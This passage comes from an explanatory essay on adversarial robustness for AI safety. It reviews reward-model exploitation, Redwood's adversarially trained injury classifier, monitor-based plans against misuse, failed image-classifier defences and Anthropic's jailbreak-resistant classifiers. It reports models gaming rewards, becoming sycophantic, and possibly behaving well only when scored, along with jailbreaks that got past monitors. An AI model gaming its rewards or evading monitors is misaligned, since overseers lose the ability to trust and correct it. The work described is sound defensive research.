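| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak grader's scores kept rising after the real improvement had stopped. On a separate medical test, the model trained with this grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak grader as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

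The strong grader helped a lot, but it couldn't make up for what the checklist left out. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who didn't use the checklist preferred its answers from before training. After training, its answers covered more of the checklist's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The results show that developers need a remedy, but not whether Greenblatt's works, because nobody corrected the graders while these models trained. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that exploitation of an imperfect reward is essentially unavoidable when a system can choose from a large enough range of behaviour.

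Whether exploitation is dangerous or merely wasteful is harder to settle. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model to look for weaknesses in a fixed reward model. After the language model learned to game programming tasks, it also became more sycophantic, flattering people or agreeing with them too readily, although nobody had rewarded it for that. This gives some support to Gleave's worry, because the model learned more than one narrow trick. But a second model that learned to spot exploitation in one subject also helped suppress it in others.

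*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models, one of which had extra reinforcement learning, on tasks with flawed scoring. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the model with the extra training exploited the flaws 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other. The flaws were in tests and software rather than in a learned reward model. One pair of models also can't show how common the effect is.

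OpenAI has developed a test for a more general tendency to please the grader. Suppose researchers lead a model to believe that its grader rewards a certain programming style, and the model adopts it. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants the same thing. The researchers therefore make the grader's wishes conflict with those of the user or developer and see whose wishes the model follows. A model that follows the grader's might behave well only when it expects to be scored, which would be a more serious failure than producing high-scoring nonsense.

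A faulty reward has also affected a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often because a reward signal used to train its "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and further training spread the habit to other modes.

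OpenAI removed the faulty signal and filtered the training data. This fits Greenblatt's account well, since the error was harmless and the company had every reason to fix it. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed that it also brought up goblins too often. Stray goblins are also easy to spot, whereas a reward model that gave slightly higher scores to confident but wrong medical advice could go unnoticed for much longer.

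Greenblatt's remedy therefore seems adequate when people have the ability and time to judge the answers. It is much weaker for work that people can't check, where developers would most want help from other models. FAR AI preferred to limit the damage a vulnerable helper model could do. Developers could keep the main system from querying its auditors, or use several very different kinds of check so that one attack would be unlikely to get past them all. FAR AI considered this approach highly neglected, unlike robustness itself.

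### Failures too rare to find by chance

Developers can't train away a mistake they never see, and ordinary tests easily miss very rare ones. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) use "high-stakes reliability" for the goal of avoiding even one catastrophic failure. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe if they look closely, but can't look closely at everything a deployed system does.

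Adversarial training suits this problem because it searches for failures rather than waiting for them to occur. If the search covers enough of the possible catastrophes, the system learns to avoid them. The hardest case would be a system that behaved well in testing and misbehaved only when its inputs showed that it was in real use.

Ziegler and his colleagues at Redwood Research tried the method on a deliberately simple task. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A smaller model, the classifier, had to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. Injury was an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophe, but a suitable one, because most people can recognise an injury and nobody can write an exact rule that covers every case. Attackers could write any text, however far from an ordinary sentence.

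The project went through four stages:

1. The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 excerpts based on fan fiction, about 10% of which contained a new injury.
2. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts that they considered injurious but the classifier scored as safe.
3. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the contractors' work to produce 12,514 more.
4. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

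After each round of attacks, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples. They kept the total number of training examples the same, so that any improvement would come from the kind of example rather than the quantity.

They also made the classifiers extremely cautious. A classifier blocked any sentence it gave even about a 0.2% chance of involving injury, so it rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. The story-writing model could generate new sentences until the classifier accepted one, so readers still rated the resulting stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

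In a test on 100,033 new excerpts, the first classifier and the one trained on all the attacks each missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. An earlier version of the paper estimates that filtering with the first classifier cut the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The caution therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction on ordinary stories, and the test was too small to detect any further gain from adversarial training.

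Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to beat the first classifier and 26 minutes to beat the last. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Attacks on the last classifier worked nearly as well on earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses had been present from the start. This is some evidence against the conjecture, described earlier, that adversarial training adds new weaknesses as it removes old ones.

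Still, 26 minutes is little protection against someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. The researchers were blunter a few months later in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, and they "fell well short of that target". After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the sentence's chance of describing an injury at 0.10% and would have let it through.

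Redwood Research also regretted the tone of its first announcement, which had given a misleading impression of success. But it did not think it had shown that the method fails, because its own choices could explain the result:

- The contractors' instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible. They mostly wrote borderline injuries, so the classifier had little practice with blatant ones.
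- The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the tricks that worked.
- The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless.
- Some of the measured gain may have come from recognising the contractors' style, without any better understanding of injuries.

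The researchers came to doubt the task as well. Their classifier failed when it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would have understood more, so they might have learned little about alignment from a better result. The catastrophes they worried about most require skilled actions, such as breaking into a data centre and showing its operators false information. A system capable of that would presumably understand what it was doing and could choose not to do it. If so, preventing skilled catastrophes may be easier than recognising every injury in a story. Image classifiers also fail because they misunderstand what they see, so many of their failures would then be poor evidence about the danger.

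This objection is good when the system being trained could itself cause the catastrophe, but weaker when that system is a helper that has to recognise one. A monitor that reads another model's plans can fail by misunderstanding them, and the other model may be good at making a bad plan look innocent. Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write very unlikely sentences because they expected that powerful misaligned systems might deliberately try to get past filters. FAR AI expected even the simple task of building a robust injury classifier to be extremely hard, because it thought anyone who could do it could probably solve many other robustness problems too.

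The project is also a small test of how much the academic work had helped. Redwood's tool found influential words by calculating gradients, much as attacks on images do. But most adversarial training for images dealt with norm-bounded changes, and Redwood wanted a defence against anything a person might write. It tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but this failed, so it paid people to write them. This version of the problem was still not crowded, despite thousands of papers on robustness.

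### People who want to do harm

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, argued that robustness also mattered because future models might help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks could get past the training, and a decade of work on adversarial examples gave little reason to expect a quick fix. O'Gara didn't think models of the time were much use to terrorists, but thought this could change within a few years.

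The argument assumes that the most dangerous models stay on their developers' computers and that customers can query them. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, however robust it was. If outsiders can't use the model at all, they can't jailbreak it.

O'Gara thought progress was possible because robustness researchers had studied language models far less than image classifiers. A company can also watch for and block suspicious customers, whereas the usual tests on images let the attacker try as often as they like.

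Greenblatt took up that last possibility, arguing that a company could prevent most catastrophic misuse even if its models were no more robust than those of 2023. He set out the full plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, using biological weapons as his main example.

The company would leave the most sensitive biology out of its general model's training data. Customers who needed that knowledge could prove their identity and pay more to use a separate model. Several different monitoring models would check the queries and answers, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak and report suspected terrorists to the police.

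The monitors can miss most dangerous queries and still catch nearly every attacker. Greenblatt supposed that an attacker needs answers to 100 queries, and that reviewers can read the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries. Suppose each dangerous query has a 5% chance of being among them. The attacker escapes only if the monitors miss all 100:

P(caught) = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

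| Queries the attacker needs | Caught, if monitors flag 5% of dangerous queries | Caught, if monitors flag 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

Greenblatt thought an attacker would need hundreds or possibly thousands of queries because he pictured the model giving many hours of expert advice. He acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough for some attackers. He doubted that this would help them much, but said he was no expert on biological weapons. The plan would catch fewer than half of attackers who needed only ten queries.

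The formula also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker. But suppose one attacker in 20 uses a method that the monitors always detect, and the other 19 use methods they never detect. The monitors still flag 5% of dangerous queries, yet they catch only 5% of attackers, however many queries each one sends. Using several kinds of monitor should make this less likely, but perhaps not by much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

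Identity checks matter for the same reason. An attacker who can open accounts freely could test methods until one worked, or spread the 100 queries over ten accounts and lose only some of those accounts. Greenblatt's plan depends on preventing this kind of practice. He acknowledged that attackers might rehearse on a copy of the system built from public models, and wanted expert testers to try that before the company relied on the plan.

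Even a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker might not be enough if there were many of them. With 200 independent attackers, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. Greenblatt therefore proposed that if more than three investigations were open at once, the company would have to shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable. This seems sensible, provided that the successful attacker isn't among the first few.

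O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that the monitors were also models that an attacker could fool. The only way to avoid that weakness completely would be to have people read everything, and he estimated the cost for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. A customer who sends 300 queries a month, each of which takes 15 seconds to read, creates an hour and a quarter of work. That costs $6.25 at $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, which is nearly the whole subscription. For a service with as many queries as Google Search, he estimated a cost of about $30 billion a year, or roughly two-thirds of his estimate of Google's profit on searches. Robust monitors could cut such costs by 90% or 99%, because people would need to read only what the monitors flagged.

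But Greenblatt never proposed that people read every query. If reviewers read 0.1% of queries, they would see fewer than one per customer every three months. Even if an expert earning $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each, the review would cost about $5 per customer a month, and Greenblatt expected to charge perhaps five times the normal price for the biology model. Cost is therefore a weak objection to his plan as long as the monitors work moderately well.

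O'Gara accepted that monitors of the time could probably flag 5% of dangerous queries while sending only 0.1% of harmless ones for review, but he was less sure that this would last. Models that accept pictures are easier to attack than text-only models, and he thought attackers might learn to evade monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could check only the model's written answers, which would usually be enough to recognise dangerous biology. Both wanted people to test the plan, since nobody had publicly built such a system. Companies have since deployed some of these safeguards.

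Greenblatt thought cybercriminals would mainly use AI to make hacking cheaper, so serious damage might take more than 100,000 queries. Monitoring could then work even if it missed more of them. But a company can't easily move programming to a separate model and may be unable to check every customer's identity, so banning people would work less well.

A reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the forum version of Greenblatt's post, agreed that layers of protection were the best near-term approach but was more worried about models that surpass human experts in weapons-related fields. Greenblatt's calculation depends on the attacker needing a long series of answers, but an attacker might need only a few requests if the model could do most of the work by itself.

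Better robustness would make nearly every part of the plan cheaper or safer. Greenblatt agreed that it would help considerably but did not think it was necessary. He also thought most people's time was better spent on preventing misaligned AI from taking over than on most research into preventing this kind of misuse. One reason was that a catastrophe caused by a company's product would threaten its business, so the company should want to pay for safeguards itself. This replaceability argument is stronger here than for reward models, because outsiders can see a jailbreak and will blame the company for it.

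O'Gara thought that robustness should take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work, and he avoided claiming that it was the best choice for any particular person. He wanted the field to develop more research directions before it grew. A subject that a dozen researchers might reasonably skip could still deserve people in a field of 10,000. Based on the 2025 estimate of 600 technical safety researchers, his upper limit would be 30 to 60 people.

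## What the research on image classifiers achieved

Most defences proposed for image classifiers failed once others attacked them properly. Adversarial training is the main exception. It has improved a good deal since 2018, but recent gains have come mostly from larger networks and more training images.

### Defences that did not last

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model and did not rely on a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack that follows it, but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

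Rounding every colour value has this effect, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye and colleagues ran the rounding step as normal but calculated the gradient as if rounding had not changed the picture. The same substitution worked on a defence whose gradient shrank towards zero over a very long calculation. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations, as Athalye had done with the rotated cat.

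The attacks beat six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible", but the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence recoded each colour value as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Two other defences survived. Both used adversarial training, and one was Mądry and colleagues'.

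The paper also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences obfuscate their gradients without showing all the signs.

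Two years after the first re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had produced better defences. Almost no designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that had passed review at a leading conference and illustrated different ideas, and they reported every one they chose. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most were no better than an undefended or standard baseline model. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

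The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they needed no new techniques. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so a designer could not test a defence by downloading one attack and running it. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He was worried that the defences failed in the same way as those of 2018, often after their designers had argued at length that they didn't.

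*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how Carlini broke four successive versions of Sabre, a defence that cleaned up each picture before an adversarially trained network classified it. In the first version, the evaluation code had replaced a good gradient with a poor approximation, and removing the approximation cut accuracy to zero. The designers then added a rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way, and later another whose gradient was zero. Carlini got past both by ignoring the rounding while he searched for an attack. The fourth version had no rounding, and he broke it with a one-character change, a minus sign.

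Reviewers could have spotted the problem with Sabre. Its designers reported about 93% accuracy under attacks large enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on a uniform grey picture. Carlini showed that GPT-4 could identify the problem from a standard checklist and a screenshot of the paper. The designers answered that language models should not judge research. They also said they had understood "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They had therefore never tested whether a competent attacker could beat it.

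These studies can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the thousands of other papers. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, and Carlini picked Sabre because it looked wrong. But these defences came from selective conferences, and the defences those conferences rejected probably would not have held up much better.

### The record on CIFAR-10

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini addressed the complaint that anyone can find bad papers to attack and that people should judge a field by its best work. The best work is easy to find because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tested models the same way since 2020. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. In its main CIFAR-10 table, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

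The table below gives the best robust accuracy reached by the end of each year, dating each model by when its paper appeared. The last column leaves out models trained on anything beyond the standard CIFAR-10 training photographs.

| Year | Any training images | Standard training images only |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 57.7% |
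| 2022 | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 58.1% |

The table has no later rows because the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed it in July 2026. Better results may exist that were never submitted. Researchers are still publishing new methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99% on CIFAR-10, but the baseline is the same small network trained without the method, not the record.

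The 2018 figure is for Mądry and colleagues' network. They measured 45.8% accuracy under their own twenty-step attack, and years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. Other defences fell much further, from 80% to 30% or from 90% to zero.

Carlini told his audience that progress had "plateaued" since 2020, although a straight line through the earlier results would have reached about 90% by 2024. "Plateaued" is slightly too harsh, since the record rose by about 8 points between the end of 2020 and 2024, but it had risen by 22 points in the two years before that. The best model still misclassifies about one picture in four under attack and one in sixteen without an attack.

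Better training methods account for much of the early improvement. One network design, WideResNet-34-10, appears on the leaderboard many times, which allows a comparison of training methods on the same network and photographs. Trained only on the standard photographs, it reached 44.0% in 2018, 56.2% in 2020 and 58.0% in 2022. Its best result from 2024 is 57.3%.

Two entries from October 2020 show the effect of extra images. The same researchers trained the same large network twice, and it reached 65.9% with additional photographs and 57.1% without them. Network size matters about as much. In 2021, some of the same researchers trained three networks using 100 million synthetic images, made by a program that had learned what CIFAR-10 pictures look like. The smallest network reached 58.5% and the largest 66.1%.

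*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) set the current record with a very large network and 300 million synthetic images. The standard training set has 50,000 images. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the model's accuracy to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to the add-on lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse.

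New ways of training on the standard photographs have added about one point since 2020, while more images and larger networks have added most of the rest. This division is approximate because some of the later gains came from better synthetic image generators, which are also new algorithms. However, people developed those generators for other reasons and would have done so without any robustness research.

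### Fort's attempt

Stanislav Fort, then at Google DeepMind, took up the problem because he was interested in alignment. He had already published on attacks, but in 2024 he spent a few months trying to build a defence from scratch. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), he called the problem a baby version of general AI alignment. In both cases, people try to convey to a machine something they can do but can't write down, such as recognising a tortoise or judging what is good. The machine's answers then match theirs nearly everywhere, but an attacker can find the exceptions. Fort thought safety researchers should solve vision first because it was the easier of the two and had good benchmarks.

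He disliked adversarial training, which he saw as patching mistakes one at a time. The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is inspired by how human eyes constantly move and see the same object at different levels of detail. The network receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 down to 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small shifts.

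The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network misclassify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly represent it as a dog, so they trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results. With a plain average, an attacker could succeed by making one layer extremely confident. To prevent this, they adjusted the scores and then used a value such as the median or third-highest score for each class. The idea came from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

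"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the record, with no adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, it reported 48%, which was above the record. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. Fort said the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than other leading methods. Attacks on the model also tended to produce pictures that looked to people like the target class, which researchers had previously seen in networks that really were robust.

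Three months later, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague announced that they had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero, but they were wrong because their code had a bug. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the picture by 8 levels from where the previous round had left it, so the total change could reach 160 levels. Fort found the bug, and they acknowledged it.

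The corrected study, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), kept within the limit and still broke most of the defence. It tested the version that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, using 100 pictures from each set. Each row after AutoAttack in the table adds something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
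|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that takes a plain average of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The unusual way of combining the layers had mostly been hiding the gradient. The attackers searched for adversarial images on a copy of the defence that didn't combine the layers this way, and the images they found also fooled the real defence. All of these techniques were several years old. The attackers also ran an existing test of whether an evaluation can find adversarial examples that are known to exist, and the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

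Fort described the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), where he also reported that a stronger version of his model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks. That figure was preliminary and, even if confirmed, is less than half the 42.7% that RobustBench lists as the best for CIFAR-100. Nobody outside the project could test the versions with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

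Fort also argued that some successful attacks on his model had changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of possible labels, most of the audience chose the same ones as the model. The benchmark counts both pictures as failures. Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence of how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial pictures looked meaningful.

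The project had some value as research. Zhang and colleagues praised its methods for generating and interpreting images, and pointed out that adversarial training had begun as an idea that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. But as an attempt to solve robustness with few resources, it failed, like most earlier defences. It failed even though Fort had read the literature, tested against AutoAttack and found what looked like independent evidence of robustness.

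### Why progress was slow

Many papers added nothing lasting, and even the work that held up advanced slowly. Poor evaluation and bad incentives mainly explain the wasted papers. A problem that was too hard, a shortage of computing power or an unavoidable loss of accuracy would instead explain the slow progress of the sound work.

The evidence for poor evaluation is the strongest, since attackers kept beating defences with methods that the designers could have used. Carlini finds this odd, because gradient descent makes checking a classifier much easier than checking ordinary software, where people have to look for bugs one by one. He told the alignment researchers that he could judge a new image defence in two days. Attackers make mistakes too. The first study of Fort's defence had a bug, but other researchers caught it within weeks.

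Carlini blames incentives for some of the bad evaluations. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He thinks researchers had little reason to spend time on a strong attack, not that they were cheating. Each of the big conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defences, and too few reviewers knew how to judge them, so some bad ones inevitably got in. Reviewers also preferred bold claims. They would usually choose a paper that claimed near-perfect accuracy against every attacker over one that defended well against a limited attacker, even though the bolder claim was almost certainly wrong.

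This account comes from one well-placed insider, and nobody seems to have measured how much the incentives matter. They can't be the whole explanation. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared the field with image generation, which went from crude pictures in 2014 to far more convincing ones in 2017, while six years of work on adversarial examples had produced much less impressive results. Image generation had the same conferences and presumably the same pressure to publish. One difference is that anyone can see when a generated face looks wrong, whereas finding out that a defence is broken requires attacking it properly.

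The leaderboard offers some evidence that researchers lacked computing power. Every model near the top used a large network and millions of extra images, and the record came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with far more computing power than most university groups. But the improvement from 71.1% to 73.7% took six times as many synthetic images and a larger network. If each further sixfold increase added as much, reaching 90% would take about 60,000 times as many images as the record used. This extrapolation from two models is crude, but it makes it hard to believe that a few more graphics cards would have solved the problem.

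Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where a figure existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the loss was 8.5 points even though the attacker had only half the usual budget. Bunzel also cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that such a trade-off can be inherent rather than a result of bad training.

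The trade-off between robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't explain much of the record, though. Between 2018 and 2024, the best model's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 87.1% to 93.7%, while its robust accuracy rose from 44.0% to 73.7%. If the trade-off had been the main obstacle, researchers would have had to give up one to gain the other. Training on extra images seems to improve both.

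In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini suggested that the field may have picked too hard a problem, because its attacker can see the entire model and change every pixel. Fort's example of the house and the sea supports this, since no defence should have to call a picture a house if people see a road. But the standard for success is lenient, as Carlini (2021) showed with a comparison borrowed from another researcher, Evans. Cryptographers aim to hold an attacker's chance of success to 1 in 2¹²⁸, and consider a system broken if that chance doubles. In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time is considered respectable, and people call it broken only when the attack always works.

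Giving attackers less information doesn't solve the problem either, since the 2026 attacks on commercial systems described earlier worked without access to the models' internals. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, distinguished three research goals: making models more reliable in general, protecting them from the worst possible attack, and protecting them from attacks that people would actually carry out. The leaderboard measures only the second, so slow progress there doesn't prove that the other two are equally hard.

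Poor evaluation and weak incentives therefore wasted a great deal of effort, but fixing them would probably not have solved robustness. RobustBench has made honest comparison easy since 2020, yet improvement has been slower since then than before. The problem itself seems to be hard, though nobody has shown whether that is because the test is strict or because of the way these networks learn.

### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

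Carlini described himself to the alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. Researchers in his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years on one small problem that any five-year-old can solve, and had made very little progress. He expected the alignment researchers' problem to be harder, because they would struggle even to define what they wanted. A program can check whether a classifier still labels an image "cat", but nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. He thought text might be easier to defend than images because an attacker has fewer possible inputs to choose from, but he didn't know how anyone would tell whether such a defence had worked.

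Carlini's main advice was to choose a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples. If an alignment plan works only if some model correctly answers every input an attacker could devise, whoever carries it out must solve that problem as well as another, and Carlini predicted that "you're going to lose." FAR AI's preference for training methods that tolerate a vulnerable helper model follows the same reasoning.

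Fort agreed with Carlini about how little the field had achieved but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought anyone trying to align a general AI system would have to fix this kind of failure, so it made sense to start with the smallest version of it. They disagree about whether an alignment plan can avoid depending on a robust model. Carlini said there were lots of ways to choose such a problem but didn't name any in his talk.

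## What changed when language models needed protection

Chatbots made robustness an urgent commercial problem. Zou and colleagues (2023) drew attention to it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, where they used an automated search to jailbreak language models. The attacks they found worked on many requests and on more than one model. The method drew heavily on image research, and the paper cites work by Goodfellow, Mądry and their colleagues.

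Since 2023, AI companies and governments have put staff and money into protecting language models, a part of robustness that academics had studied little. This period is therefore a rough natural experiment in what new effort can achieve. It is rough because the models, the attackers and the definition of success all changed at the same time.

Much of the new effort came from organisations that build the most advanced models or have special access to them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested such models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections during testing. Few university researchers get such access. The institute also reports that it has invested in outside research and run a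 joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the month before it released the model by moving staff from other teams.

### Classifiers that guard a chatbot

Anthropic's best-documented defence uses helper models to monitor the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one classifier checks each question. Another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the response partway through.

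To train the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample questions and answers for each category. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions that used known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new training data.

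Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants over two months. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task, though the figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

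This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 4,700 hours divided among 183 people is about 26 hours each. In later tests of a similar system, the people who found universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, so many of the original participants may have stopped too soon. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, while the chatbot alone refused 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats.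 Four teams won $55,000 between them, and one got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the weaknesses attackers had found and reduce the compute the system needed. They replaced the two separate checks with a classifier that considers each answer together with its question. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one had to check only about 10% of traffic.

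The final version begins with a check that takes even less computation, called a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot calculates as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one openly available model would need about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores.

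The probe and the classifier also make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. That is what Greenblatt's plan for several monitors would need.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per million attempts | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Ordinary requests refused |
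|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because attackers found so few jailbreaks. Even if the last system were no better than the first, attackers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems together look better than the first, with 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, but the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

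People in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system also produced no universal jailbreak, but one may still exist, as it did for the third.

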